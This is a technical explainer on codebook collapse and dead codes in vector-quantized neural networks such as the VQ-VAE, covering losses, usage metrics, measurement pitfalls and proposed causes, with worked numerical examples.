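# Codebook collapse and dead codes in vector-quantized neural networks

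## How a vector-quantized layer works and what a dead code is

Vector quantization compresses data by replacing each incoming vector with the nearest one in a list of reference vectors, so that only the reference vector's position in the list needs to be stored or sent. The method is much older than deep learning, and some speech recognisers used it in the late 1980s. A vector-quantized neural network makes the same replacement in the middle of the network and learns the list during training, along with its other weights. The list is called the codebook, each position in it is a code, and the vector stored there is the code vector.

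A well-known problem with vector-quantized networks is that, during training, a few codes come to take most of the assignments while the others fall out of use and stop learning. Practitioners call the unused codes dead codes and the general condition codebook collapse. Both result from how the layer picks a code and which parts of the network each training signal reaches.

### From encoder output to code

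The neural version comes from DeepMind, where van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, introduced the vector-quantized variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE. An autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild its input from a compressed version of it. In the VQ-VAE an encoder turns the input x into a vector z, the encoder output. The layer measures the distance from z to each of the K code vectors e₁, …, e_K and selects the closest:

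k = argmin_j ‖z − e_j‖

The decoder then receives e_k in place of z and has to rebuild x from that.

The encoder usually produces many outputs for one input, and the layer handles each separately. In van den Oord and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the encoder turned a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 outputs, and the layer replaced each output with one of 512 code vectors. Identifying one code out of 512 takes 9 bits, so storing the grid takes roughly 43 times fewer bits than storing the pixels. The rebuilt images looked only slightly blurrier than the originals. A second model can then learn which grids of codes are plausible and produce new ones, which the decoder turns into images.

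The nearest-code rule divides the space of encoder outputs into K regions, one around each code vector, with flat boundaries halfway between neighbours. These are called Voronoi regions (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Stationarity*). As long as no two code vectors coincide, every code has a region, however badly placed the code is, but that region might contain no encoder outputs.

### What each part of the loss moves

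The VQ-VAE trains on a sum of three terms:

L = −log p(x | q) + ‖sg(z) − e_k‖² + β‖z − sg(e_k)‖²

Here q is the vector that goes into the decoder, equal in value to e_k, and sg, short for stop-gradient, marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. (The 2017 paper prints the first term without its minus sign.)

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is often the squared error between x and the decoder's copy of it, and it trains both the encoder and the decoder. The second term, the codebook loss, pulls the selected code vector towards the encoder output and updates only that vector. The third term, the commitment loss, measures the same distance with the stop-gradient on the other side, so it pulls the encoder output towards the code vector and trains only the encoder. Van den Oord and colleagues added it because encoder outputs could otherwise grow without limit when the code vectors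 trained more slowly than the encoder. They set β to 0.25 and saw little change in results for values between 0.1 and 2.0.

Papers differ in which loss term β multiplies, so anyone copying settings from another paper should check. *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (Huh et al., 2023) puts β on the codebook loss and 1 − β on the commitment loss, and calls the two together "commitment loss". Its suggested β of 0.9 therefore puts most of the weight on moving the codebook. *Soft Convex Quantization* (2023) reverses the two weights.

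The selection step has no useful derivative. A small change in z leaves the selected code vector the same, so the derivative is zero, and a change that crosses a boundary makes the output jump. With ordinary backpropagation, the encoder would therefore learn nothing from the reconstruction loss. The straight-through estimator copies the gradient at the decoder input to the encoder output, as if the layer had left z unchanged. It can be written as q = z + sg(e_k − z), which has the value e_k and a derivative of 1 with respect to z. Because e_k is inside the stop-gradient, sg, the reconstruction loss never updates the code vectors. The method is older than the VQ-VAE. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and call it clearly biased; *Variable-rate discrete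 representation learning* (2021) adds that it is still effective. The error arises because the gradient is computed at e_k but applied at z. Huh and colleagues show that with a smooth enough decoder the error is at most proportional to the distance between these points, and *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) also derives a bound from that distance. A poorly placed codebook can therefore also give the encoder worse gradients. However, the error can also shrink when the codebook has failed, because after a collapse the encoder can learn to output the few remaining code vectors almost exactly.

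Many implementations drop the codebook loss and place the code vectors by averaging. If the assignments stayed fixed, the best position for a code vector would be the mean of the encoder outputs assigned to it, which is the update step of the clustering algorithm k-means. A training batch contains only a sample of those outputs, so van den Oord and colleagues describe a running version, though they did not use it in their own experiments. For each code it tracks a count N and a sum m:

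N ← γN + (1 − γ)n

m ← γm + (1 − γ)s

e = m / N

where n is the number of encoder outputs in the batch that selected the code, s is the sum of those outputs, and γ is a decay rate, for which they recommend 0.99. Huh and colleagues point out that in its simplest form, e ← (1 − η)e + ηz, the moving average is the same thing as gradient descent on the codebook loss with learning rate η. The substitute also gives an unselected code nothing to learn from. When n is zero, N and m shrink by the same factor, and their ratio, the code vector, stays where it was.

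### One assignment by hand

If a layer has three code vectors, e₁ = (1, 1), e₂ = (4, 0) and e₃ = (0, 5), and the encoder outputs z = (2, 1), then the squared distances from z to the code vectors are 1, 5 and 20. The layer selects the closest one, e₁, and sends (1, 1) to the decoder.

The codebook loss is 1. Its gradient with respect to e₁ is 2(e₁ − z) = (−2, 0), so a gradient step with learning rate 0.1 moves e₁ to (1.2, 1), closer to z. On the encoder's side, the commitment loss with β = 0.25 contributes 2β(z − e₁) = (0.5, 0). Suppose the reconstruction loss has gradient (0.2, −0.4) at the decoder input. The straight-through estimator copies this gradient unchanged to the encoder output. Adding the commitment term gives a total gradient there of (0.7, −0.4).

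The layer also compared z with e₂ and e₃, but neither vector appears in the loss, so both have a gradient of exactly zero and stay at (4, 0) and (0, 5) after the step. Lu and colleagues state the general rule, in which the selected code vector moves a fraction of the way towards the encoder output and every other code vector keeps its old value. Huh and colleagues note that a codebook gets a sparse gradient, unlike an ordinary linear layer, which gets a dense one.

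A single step like this does no harm, since a later input may select code 2. But the region of code 1 is large. Before the step, it contains every point (a, b) for which 3a − b < 7 and 8b − 2a < 23. Suppose the data set produces only four encoder outputs, (2, 1), (1, 2), (0, 0) and (2, 2), all of which lie in that region. If the encoder doesn't change, e₁ settles at their mean, (1.25, 1.25), and e₂ and e₃ never move, because no outputs fall in their regions.

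### Dead codes and collapse

Codes 2 and 3 in the example are dead codes, meaning that no input selects them over a stated evaluation set or stretch of training. Whether a code counts as dead depends on that set or stretch, which varies a good deal. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) counts assignments over the last 10 batches and treats a code as inactive if its count stays below a threshold, while Huh and colleagues require 20 training iterations without use. A code that represents something rare could be classed as unused by either test and still be selected on the full data set. In real training, the encoder also keeps changing, so a code that many inputs select early on can lose them later.

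Codebook collapse, or index collapse, occurs when a small share of the codes receives all or nearly all assignments. Papers define the term differently. *Soft Convex Quantization* applies it when the layer uses only a small fraction of its code vectors. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) applies it when the layer selects only a subset frequently, so a collapsed codebook can still include many codes that are used rarely but are not dead. Neither paper's definition includes a threshold. Posterior collapse is a different problem, in which a powerful decoder learns to ignore the compressed representation. Van den Oord and colleagues presented the VQ-VAE as a solution to posterior collapse.

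The image and speech models of 2017 had codebooks of 512 codes or fewer. A year later, Kaiser, Roy and colleagues (2018) tried 65,536 in *Fast Decoding in Sequence Models Using Discrete Latent Variables* and gave an early description of index collapse. Their network was meant to speed up machine translation by compressing the target sentence into a sequence of codes one eighth as long. After 500,000 training steps, the plain vector-quantized layer used 5% of its codes, roughly 3,000. Training the code vectors by moving average had not prevented the collapse. The translations were close to useless, scoring 2.78 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. The team then split each encoder output in half and gave each half its own small codebook, which kept the number of possible combinations at 65,536. Usage rose to 74.5% and BLEU to 19.7. Splitting also changes the structure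 of the codebook, so dead codes may not account for the whole improvement.

### Where the layers are used and what collapse costs

Most of the work on collapse concerns tokenizers, networks that turn images or sound into sequences of discrete symbols for a generative model to learn from. Fang and colleagues list VQGAN, LlamaGen and VAR as image tokenizers. In audio, the model in the 2017 paper compressed raw speech to a sequence of codes 64 times shorter than the waveform. Collapse reduces a tokenizer's capacity, which Fang and colleagues put at a nominal T log₂ K bits, where T is the number of symbols per input and K is the number of codes. If only a share u of the codes is alive, each symbol can carry at most log₂(uK) bits, which is log₂(1/u) fewer than planned. A codebook with half its codes dead therefore loses one bit per symbol, and the translation model of Kaiser and colleagues lost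 about 4.3 of its 16. A moderate share of dead codes removes few bits, but log₂(uK) is an upper limit, and uneven use of the living codes lowers the actual number further.

A layer that carries fewer bits should reconstruct its input less accurately, and *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* finds that inactive code vectors and uneven code use are correlated with poorer reconstruction. This matters most to anyone who enlarges a codebook hoping for finer detail, because collapse can be especially pronounced in large codebooks, as Fang and colleagues note.

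In other uses, the individual code matters as well as the bit count. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a speech model with 128 codes and no information about phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. They then matched each code to the phoneme it most often accompanied, and the match was right 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for a random representation. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, built on this kind of correspondence. They placed codebooks inside transformers, the networks behind current language models, so that a researcher could read a hidden state as a handful of codes. When they tested the idea on number sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, they found codes that reliably marked one particular state. Collapse leaves such a network with fewer codes to distinguish states. If a layer passes on one code at a time and fewer than 100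 of its codes are alive, at least two states have to share a code, and a person reading the codes cannot tell those states apart.

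## Measuring how much of a codebook is used

Every common measure of codebook use is based on how often the layer selects each code when a set of inputs is run through the network. If code k is selected n_k times in N assignments, its share of use is p_k = n_k / N.

A network with several codebooks needs a separate usage measurement for each, because an average could hide a collapse in one of them. Many audio codecs, for example, use residual quantization, in which each codebook after the first encodes the error left by the one before it. *ERVQ* (2024) measures every codebook in such a stack separately.

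### Utilization

Utilization is the share of codes with a count above zero:

U = (number of codes with n_k > 0) / K

The formula in *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides by N, the number of assignments, but the later version of the paper, *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, divides by K.

Because utilization is a percentage of K, it can fall when the codebook grows even if the network uses as many codes as before. In the later paper's ImageNet experiments, a plain vector-quantized layer used 2.5% of 16,384 codes, 0.9% of 50,000 and 0.4% of 100,000, which is between 400 and 450 codes in each case. The speech codec in *UMelCodec* (2026) used all of its codes at K = 8,192 and about 70% at K = 16,384, so utilization fell while the number of living codes rose by roughly 40%. The number of living codes is therefore worth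 reporting next to the percentage.

Utilization also counts a code selected once the same as a code selected a million times. A layer that uses its four codes 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the time has 100% utilization, the same as a layer that uses each code 25% of the time.

### Entropy and perplexity

Entropy takes the shares into account:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

It is measured in bits, and a code with p_k = 0 adds nothing. Perplexity turns it back into a number of codes:

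P = 2^H

In the four-code example, H = 0.7 × 0.515 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.36 bits, and the perplexity P is about 2.6. The layer therefore has the same entropy as one with about 2.6 equally used codes. Perplexity ranges from 1, when only one code is used, to K, when all K codes are used equally.

Utilization and perplexity can rank two methods in opposite orders. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* compares several quantizers on identical encoder outputs from the image tokenizer VAR. With 8,192 codes, a codebook trained by moving average had a utilization of 99.8% and a perplexity of 2,499, while one trained by an online clustering method had a utilization of 73.9% and a perplexity of 3,589. The second codebook had a higher perplexity because its assignments were spread more evenly over the codes it used.

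Perplexity alone is not enough either, because it doesn't distinguish dead codes from uneven use. A codebook with two equally used codes and two dead ones has a perplexity of 2. A codebook with four living codes used 81.1%, 6.3%, 6.3% and 6.3% of the time has almost the same perplexity. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) reports a perplexity of about 139 for a codebook of 400, which could mean 139 evenly used codes or 400 unevenly used ones. Dividing perplexity by the number of living codes distinguishes the two cases, because the result is 1 when the living codes are used equally. For the two VAR codebooks, it is 0.31 and 0.59.

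Some papers use natural logarithms and write P = exp(H), which gives the same perplexity as long as the exponential and the logarithm use the same base. Raising 2 to an entropy in natural units would give 122 instead of 1,024 for a codebook whose 1,024 entries are used equally often. *Self-Organising Neural Discrete Representation Learning à la Kohonen* (2023) mistakenly omits the minus sign from its printed formula, which would make every perplexity 1 or less, although the paper reports values above 300.

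For comparisons between codebooks of different sizes, *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) divides entropy by its maximum and calls the result entropy efficiency:

η = H / log₂ K

An entropy efficiency of 1 means perfectly even use, but values that look close to 1 can still describe quite uneven use. *LGQ* (Altun, Cakiroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six image quantizers with 16,384 codes each, trained on the same network. One of them, SimVQ, had full utilization and an entropy efficiency of 0.854, but its perplexity was 3,981, or 24% of the codebook size. Perplexity as a fraction of codebook size, P/K, equals K^(η − 1), where η is the entropy efficiency. An efficiency of 0.9 therefore corresponds to 50% of a codebook of 1,024 and 33% of a codebook of 65,536. This may be why *Product-Quantised Image Representation for High-Quality Image Synthesis*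 (2025) reports that normalised perplexity changes with codebook size while normalised entropy hardly does.

### The sorted usage curve

A single number cannot show where the unevenness lies. For that, the practitioner sorts the codes from least to most used and plots the running total of their shares. This is the Lorenz curve, which economists use for income. If p₍₁₎ ≤ p₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍K₎ are the sorted shares, the curve passes through the points

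(j/K, p₍₁₎ + … + p₍j₎) for j = 1, …, K

If all codes are used equally, the curve is the diagonal. In the four-code example, it climbs slowly to 30% of assignments over the first three quarters of the codes and then jumps to 100%. Dead codes appear as a flat stretch of length 1 − U along the bottom, and a few dominant codes appear as a steep rise at the right-hand edge. Altun and colleagues report the share of assignments that goes to the most used 1% of codes, which can be read from one point near that edge. It was 1.9% for their own method, 28.9% for SimVQ and 43.4% for another quantizer, RotVQ.

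*Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* uses Lorenz curves, drawn on the ImageNet validation set, to follow the effect of three changes to training: starting the code vectors from encoder outputs, resetting inactive ones, and cutting the code vectors from 64 dimensions to 16. With each change, the curve moved closer to the diagonal, perplexity rose and reconstruction error fell, both in a network with one codebook and in a network with two. The authors conclude that better use of the codebook is a key driver of accuracy. The evidence is weakest for the third change, because they also enlarged the codebook, which could reduce the error by itself.

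The Gini coefficient, twice the area between the curve and the diagonal, summarises the curve in one number. It is 0 for even use, 0.45 for the four-code example, and close to 1 when a few codes of a large codebook take nearly everything. *Decoupled Residual Quantization for Robust Semantic IDs in Recommendation* (2026), which assigns codes to the items in a recommender system, reports it together with perplexity and the number of living codes. Two of its results show why the Gini coefficient needs those companions:

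| Codebook of 4,096 | Living codes | Perplexity | Gini | Gini among living codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQ-VAE, first level | 512 | 481 | 0.899 | 0.19 |
| DRQ-VAE+CL, deepest level | 2,389 | 699 | 0.865 | 0.77 |

The last column follows from the others, because G = 1 − U(1 − G_living). The two overall coefficients are close, but for nearly opposite reasons. The first codebook has lost seven eighths of its codes and uses the rest quite evenly. The second has kept more than half of its codes, but a minority of those receive most of the assignments.

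### How many assignments to count

All of these numbers depend on how many assignments went into them. Suppose K codes are equally likely and the assignments are independent. One assignment misses a given code with probability 1 − 1/K, and N assignments all miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)^N, which is close to exp(−N/K). The expected share of codes seen is therefore about

1 − exp(−N/K)

If all 65,536 codes in a codebook are used equally often, a batch of 8,192 assignments will include only about 12% of them. Perplexity is also too low in a small batch, because it cannot exceed the number of assignments. In this batch it would be about 7,500. Uneven use lowers the expected share of codes further, and the similarity of neighbouring patches in an image usually does too.

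The formula changes how some published figures should be interpreted. In *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) measured the LlamaGen image tokenizer's codebook usage over a queue of 65,536 entries, which covers only 256 images at 256 codes per image.

| Codebook size | Measured usage | Expected if use were perfectly even |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
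| 8,192 | 75.0% | 99.97% |
| 16,384 | 97.0% | 98.2% |
| 32,768 | 85.0% | 86.5% |

A healthy codebook would show almost the same drop from 97% to 85%, so the drop need not mean that a collapse has begun. The 75% usage at 8,192 codes is a real shortfall. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* lists 97.0% for LlamaGen in the same column as 99.9% for VQGAN-LC, another tokenizer with the same number of codes. The short queue could account for 1.8 of the 2.9 percentage points between them.

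If all K codes are equally likely, the number of assignments N must be at least K ln K for the expected number of missing codes to fall below one. For 65,536 codes, that is about 727,000 assignments, or about 2,840 images at 256 codes each.

### Per batch, per epoch or on held-out data

Counts from a single batch are useful for following a training run because they take little compute and describe the encoder as it is now. *DES-JEPA* (2026), a model of event sequences, computes perplexity over a batch, as does the 2023 paper on Kohonen's method. Batch measurements are meaningful mainly when the batch contains many more assignments than the codebook has codes, which is often not the case for large codebooks. In Altun and colleagues' training setup, each processor handled 2,048 assignments at a time, an eighth of the number of codes in their codebook.

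Counting over an epoch, one pass through the training data, includes enough inputs, but the encoder changes during that time, so a code that lost its last input halfway through still counts as used. The problem is worse when the count covers the whole run, as it appears to in *FOUNDv2* (2025), which defines utilization as the percentage of codes used "during training". *DiVeQ* (2025) reports usage per epoch but perplexity for a typical batch, so a gap between the two curves doesn't necessarily mean that codes are used unevenly.

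Finished codebooks are best compared on a held-out set with the network frozen, and several recent papers use one. *UMelCodec* counts codes over its entire test set, and *NSVQ* (2026) counts codes activated at least once during evaluation on the ImageNet validation set. Utilization still depends on the data chosen. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* took codebooks trained on ImageNet and tested them on photographs of faces. Utilization fell from 14.5% to 12.5% for the moving-average codebook and rose from 22.2% to 33.2% for the online clustering one. A utilization figure should therefore come with the data set, the number of assignments and the codebook size.

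### Dead, rare and duplicate codes

Counting assignments over more images helps distinguish dead codes from rarely used ones. Altun and colleagues measured RotVQ's utilization at 79.9% on 5,000 images and 89.83% on the full ImageNet validation set. The smaller sample already contained an average of 78 assignments per code, enough to reveal every code if use had been even, so the roughly 1,600 codes that appeared only in the larger set were rarely used. Comparing which codes are missing at successive checkpoints also helps. In another of the team's runs, 3,300 codes never received an assignment, which is much stronger evidence that they were dead than a single low utilization percentage would be.

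A running count can also track code usage during training. *Memory Bank Compression for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the same smoothed count for each code as a codebook trained by moving average, and marks the code inactive when the count falls below a threshold. With a decay rate of 0.99, the count covers roughly the last 100 batches. The threshold has to suit the batch size, because the count for an evenly used code settles near N/K, where N is the number of assignments per batch and K is the number of codes. With 2,048 assignments and 16,384 codes, N/K is 0.125, so a threshold of 1 would mark almost all of a healthy codebook inactive. *DES-JEPA* instead counts the consecutive steps in which a code has been underused, and resets the count to zero as soon as the code recovers.

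Any summary of codebook use needs to report rare codes separately from dead ones. *MTVCraft* (2025), which encodes human motion, groups its codes by frequency on 6,400 test samples and places 30.3% of them in the lowest band, with frequencies below 1%. The paper compares this favourably with an unused rate of 50% in other work, but the figures are not comparable because the lowest band starts at zero and so includes both rare and dead codes.

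Duplicate codes are harder to find because the measures so far count them as separate codes, which makes usage look better. If the 70% code in the four-code example split into two nearly identical codes with 35% each, utilization would stay at 100% and perplexity would rise from 2.6 to 4.2, but the decoder would receive almost no new information. (An exact copy would probably look dead instead, because most implementations break ties in favour of the lower index.) Finding duplicates requires comparing the code vectors themselves. *MTVCraft* plots the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two directions agree, for every pair of codes. In a layer that selects codes by distance, it is better to compare the distance between neighbouring code vectors with the typical distance from an encoder output to its code vector, since two vectors can point the same way and still be far apart. Effective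 dimension, the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance, helps detect a different problem, in which the code vectors are distinct but vary along only a few directions in the space.

The table lists the most likely explanation for each combination of readings. These explanations apply when the network is frozen and, except in the first two rows, the count is well above K ln K.

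| Reading | Likely condition |
|---|---|
| Utilization close to 1 − exp(−N/K) and well below 100% | Count too short; use may be even |
| Utilization keeps rising as the evaluation set grows | Rare codes that a short count mistakes for dead ones |
| Low utilization, perplexity close to the number of living codes | Many dead codes, with the rest used evenly |
| Low utilization, perplexity far below the number of living codes | Many dead codes, with a few of the rest dominating |
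| Utilization near 100%, perplexity far below K | Few or no dead codes, but a few codes dominate and many are rare |
| Utilization near 100%, perplexity near K, many code vectors almost touching | Duplicate codes |
| Utilization near 100%, perplexity near K, code vectors well separated | Full and even use |

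## Why unused codes stay unused

Further training fails to revive dead codes because each step moves only the code vectors that were selected. The step also changes the encoder's weights, which all inputs share, so the encoder's output for every input can move. A code that loses its last input therefore stays where it is while the outputs keep moving.

### Three codes on a line

Suppose codes A, B and C have code vectors 0, 1 and 2, and the data set produces three encoder outputs, also at 0, 1 and 2. Each code has one output, and the quantization error is zero. An encoder update then shifts the outputs to 1.6, 2.6 and 3.6. The boundary between B and C is at 1.5, so all three outputs are now assigned to C.

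C starts to move towards the mean of its outputs, which is 2.6. Once C passes 2.2, the output at 1.6 is closer to B and is assigned to B again. B then moves to 1.6, and C moves to 3.1, the mean of its two remaining outputs.

| Stage | A | B | C | Outputs per code (A, B, C) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Just after the shift | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 3 | 1.03 |
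| C halfway to 2.6 | 0 | 1 | 2.3 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.71 |
| Settled | 0 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.17 |

A stays unused because its region ends halfway to B, and every output lies beyond that point. The boundary is at 0.5 when B is at 1 and at 0.8 once B has settled, while the lowest output is at 1.6. This was not due to chance, because every step used every output. A would be selected again only if the encoder moved an output below 0.8, and the commitment loss discourages that by keeping each output near its current code vector.

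The speed of the shift matters more than its length. If the encoder had moved the outputs by 0.4 four times, and the codes had caught up after each move, no output would have crossed a boundary and all three codes would have survived. A simple model gives the limit. Suppose that neighbouring codes are a distance Δ apart, that the outputs move by v per step in one direction, and that a code covers a fraction η of the distance to its output whenever the output selects it. If that happens once every m steps, the output's lead over the code grows until it reaches mv/η just before each update. The code keeps its output only if this lead stays below Δ/2, so the drift must satisfy

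v < ηΔ / 2m

With Δ = 1 and η = 0.1, a code updated at every step tolerates a drift of 0.05 per step. If 2,048 assignments per step are spread evenly over 16,384 codes, each code is updated about once every eight steps and tolerates a drift of only about 0.006 per step. Enlarging a codebook without enlarging the batch therefore makes its codes more likely to fall out of use.

### A loss that ignores unselected codes

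Huh and colleagues presented their 2023 paper as the first, to their knowledge, to investigate the root cause of collapse, where earlier work had concentrated on remedies. They begin by rewriting the quantizer's loss as an average over the N encoder outputs:

D = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖zᵢ − eⱼ‖²

D averages the squared distance from each output to its nearest code vector, so a code that is nearest to no output doesn't affect it. In the settled state of the example, D is 0.17, and it would still be 0.17 if A lay at −100. An average over the distances from each code to its nearest output would include the distance from A to 1.6, and its gradient would pull A towards the data. Huh and colleagues call the actual loss asymmetric because it measures distance only from outputs to codes, and they conclude that a code that has dropped out of use will probably stay unused.

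The loss can therefore settle at a poor value. Its minimum is the best k-means clustering of the outputs, which is NP-hard to find, and gradient descent makes only local moves towards it. In the worst case, one code sits at the mean of all the outputs and D equals their variance. The example nearly ends this way. If B had started at 0.5 instead of 1, the output at 1.6 would have been 1.1 away from B and 1.0 away from C once C had settled at 2.6. All three outputs would have stayed assigned to C, and D would have stayed at 0.67, with a zero gradient for every code vector.

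### Drift away from a good start

A one-sided loss explains why dead codes stay dead, but not why they first stop being assigned encoder outputs. Huh and colleagues attribute this to internal codebook covariate shift, a version of internal covariate shift, which is the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as earlier layers learn. The encoder outputs move, and the codebook is slow to follow because it is updated sparsely. A large learning rate can move the outputs so far that many codes lose their assignments at once.

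They observed this in ResNet18, an image classifier, with a 1,024-code quantizer placed about halfway through the network. They had initialized the code vectors with k-means, so every code was in use at the start. After one gradient step, fewer than half were, and over the first 16 steps usage fell towards 1%. But another ResNet18 that they initialized with k-means finished training with 81.4% of its codes active. They also found that a small vision transformer collapsed unless the learning rate rose gradually at the start of training. They attribute this to smaller early steps giving the code vectors time to catch up, which is consistent with the limit on v above.

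In *Beyond Stationarity*, published in February 2026, Lu and colleagues turned the observation into an argument. They assume that k-means has placed the code vectors, so each one is the mean of the outputs in its region. If the encoder were frozen, this codebook would be a fixed point of the usual update. With a batch of one input, x₁, the step moves the code vector of x₁ and changes the encoder's weights by Δθ. For another input, x₂, in a different region, the encoder output changes to approximately

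z(x₂) + J(x₂)Δθ

where J(x₂) is the derivative of that output with respect to the weights. The code vector for x₂ has not moved. If the change carries the output across a boundary, the code loses x₂, and if it has no other inputs, it stops learning. The paper concludes that the moving encoder is the fundamental cause of collapse.

Its toy demonstrations use 16 codes and a cloud of 1,500 points that shifts, stretches, shrinks or splits while the code vectors follow by moving average, and some codes are left behind. The demonstrations are little evidence of how fast real encoders drift. In the shifting case, the first update moves the cloud by about 1.4 units, which is more than its standard deviation of 1 along each axis.

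The same six authors tested a trained network in *NSVQ*, published in June 2026. Their measure of encoder drift uses a fixed set of images and compares the encoder's outputs at two checkpoints:

drift = √( mean of ‖z_now − z_before‖² / d )

Here d is the number of dimensions, and the mean is over every image and every position in its output grid. Because the images stay the same, the measure captures only changes in the encoder. It depends on the scale of the outputs, so a value from one network means little for another unless it is compared with the spacing of the codes.

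To rule out poor starting positions as the explanation, the team first trained an autoencoder without a quantizer until it converged. They ran k-means on its outputs to place the code vectors, then inserted the quantizer and resumed training. Utilization still fell, so good starting positions were not enough to keep the codes in use. The drift from one optimizer step to the next stayed above zero, but this does not prove that drift caused the decline, because some drift occurs in any training run and inserting the quantizer also changes what the decoder receives.

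### Does a larger batch help?

Lu and colleagues predicted from their argument that fewer codes would fall behind with a larger batch, because it updates more codes at each step. They trained a standard VQ-VAE with 64 codes at several batch sizes on CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 photographs of faces. The rFID, a distance between the statistics of reconstructed and original images, fell consistently as the batch grew, meaning the reconstructions improved.

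The result fits the prediction but is weak evidence for the mechanism. The reported results cover image quality but not how many codes were in use. The encoder turns each 256-pixel image into a 64 by 64 grid of outputs, so one image supplies 4,096 assignments, or 64 per code. If all the codes were used equally and independently, hardly any would go unused in a training step, even with one image per batch. But neighbouring patches of a face resemble each other, so a larger batch could still reach codes for rarer colours and textures. It would also give the encoder a less noisy gradient, which might reduce the drift.

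The example on the line contradicts the paper's further claim that a batch containing the whole data set would eliminate dead codes by updating every code at every step. All the outputs took part in every step, but A still died because, between one codebook update and the next, the encoder moved A's output across the boundary. In the ResNet18 run, more than half of the codes also dropped out after one step. A 224-pixel image yields 784 outputs at that depth of the network, so even a few dozen images supply many assignments per code. A larger batch reduces the waiting time m in the limit on v, but it cannot protect a code from a single large jump.

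### From quantization error to worse gradients

So far, the encoder drifts and the codebook suffers. *NSVQ* adds an influence in the other direction, through the error in the straight-through gradient. Huh and colleagues had already defined the size of this error as the gradient gap, the difference between the gradient that the encoder receives and the one it would receive without a quantizer:

gap = ‖J(x)ᵀ∇ℓ(z) − J(x)ᵀ∇ℓ(e_k)‖

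where ℓ is the loss as a function of the decoder's input. Their bound for a smooth decoder follows from this definition. If ∇ℓ changes by at most M per unit of distance, then

gap ≤ ‖J(x)‖ · M · ‖z − e_k‖

For small quantization errors, *NSVQ* also approximates the difference between the two gradients as J(x)ᵀH(e_k − z), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ at z. The difference therefore grows with the quantization error and with the curvature of the loss.

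The example shows how this can increase drift. Just after the shift, one output is at 3.6 and its code vector, C, is at 2. Suppose the loss is ℓ(q) = ½(q − 3)², so the best decoder input is 3. Without a quantizer, the gradient at 3.6 would be 0.6, and gradient descent would move the output left, towards 3. With the straight-through estimator, the output receives the gradient at 2, which is −1, so it moves right, away from both 3 and C. The commitment loss with β = 0.25 adds a gradient of 0.8, which is too small to reverse this.

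*NSVQ* combines these steps into a feedback loop. The encoder's outputs drift away from the codebook, codes die, the remaining codes represent the outputs less accurately, the gradients get worse, and the encoder drifts more. The last step is the least certain, because the formula implies that the gradient will change, but not necessarily that it will grow. The loop also has a limit. In the runs of Huh and colleagues, the gap rose sharply when the codes died but shrank once the encoder had adapted to the remaining ones. If the loop occurs, it is probably strongest early in training.

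*NSVQ* tested whether drift causes collapse by multiplying the encoder's learning rate by 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 or 10 and leaving the other settings alone. In a plain vector-quantized network, a higher rate increased both drift and assignment churn, which is the share of grid positions whose code changes between checkpoints. Utilization collapsed as the rate rose, and rFID became much worse. The paper then repeated the runs with a loss term that pulls nearby unselected codes towards the encoder outputs and a rule that replaces dead codes. Drift and churn still rose with the learning rate, but utilization and rFID barely changed.

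This is the best evidence that a fast-moving encoder can cause collapse. The high learning rate probably did not just break the encoder, since the same rates did little harm in the protected runs, where the codebook could keep up. But the test did not measure the gradient gap, so it supports the first half of the loop, that drift causes dead codes, better than the second half, that dead codes cause more drift. Comparing the drift of protected and unprotected runs at the same learning rate would test the second half. If dead codes increase drift, the unprotected encoder should move more.

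Freezing the encoder does not bring dead codes back into use. Its outputs can no longer move away from the live codes, but they cannot move back to a dead one either. On CelebA, another set of face photographs, the team froze the encoder late in training without using either protection, and utilization ended at 36%.

### Mismatched distributions

In *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching*, Fang and colleagues emphasise where the code vectors lie relative to the encoder outputs, regardless of how they got there. If the two distributions differ, some codes are dead because they are not the nearest code to any output.

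In the simplest experiment, which involved no training, encoder outputs were drawn at random from one disk and code vectors from another of the same size, and the assignments were counted. When the disks were furthest apart, the outputs used 2% of the codes and the perplexity was 3.8. When the disks were aligned, the outputs used 100% of the codes and the perplexity was 344.9. Drawing the code vectors from a larger disk with the same centre considerably reduced both utilization and perplexity. Drawing them from a smaller one reduced utilization only slightly but perplexity sharply.

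The paper also proves a limiting result for outputs that fill a bounded region. A randomly drawn codebook achieves full utilization, and a quantization error that shrinks to zero as the codebook grows, if and only if the code vectors and the outputs cover the same region. Their densities can differ within it. The result applies to large samples, and a small codebook can depart from it. In the example on the line, B was outside the range of the shifted outputs, 1.6 to 3.6, but was still the nearest code to one of them.

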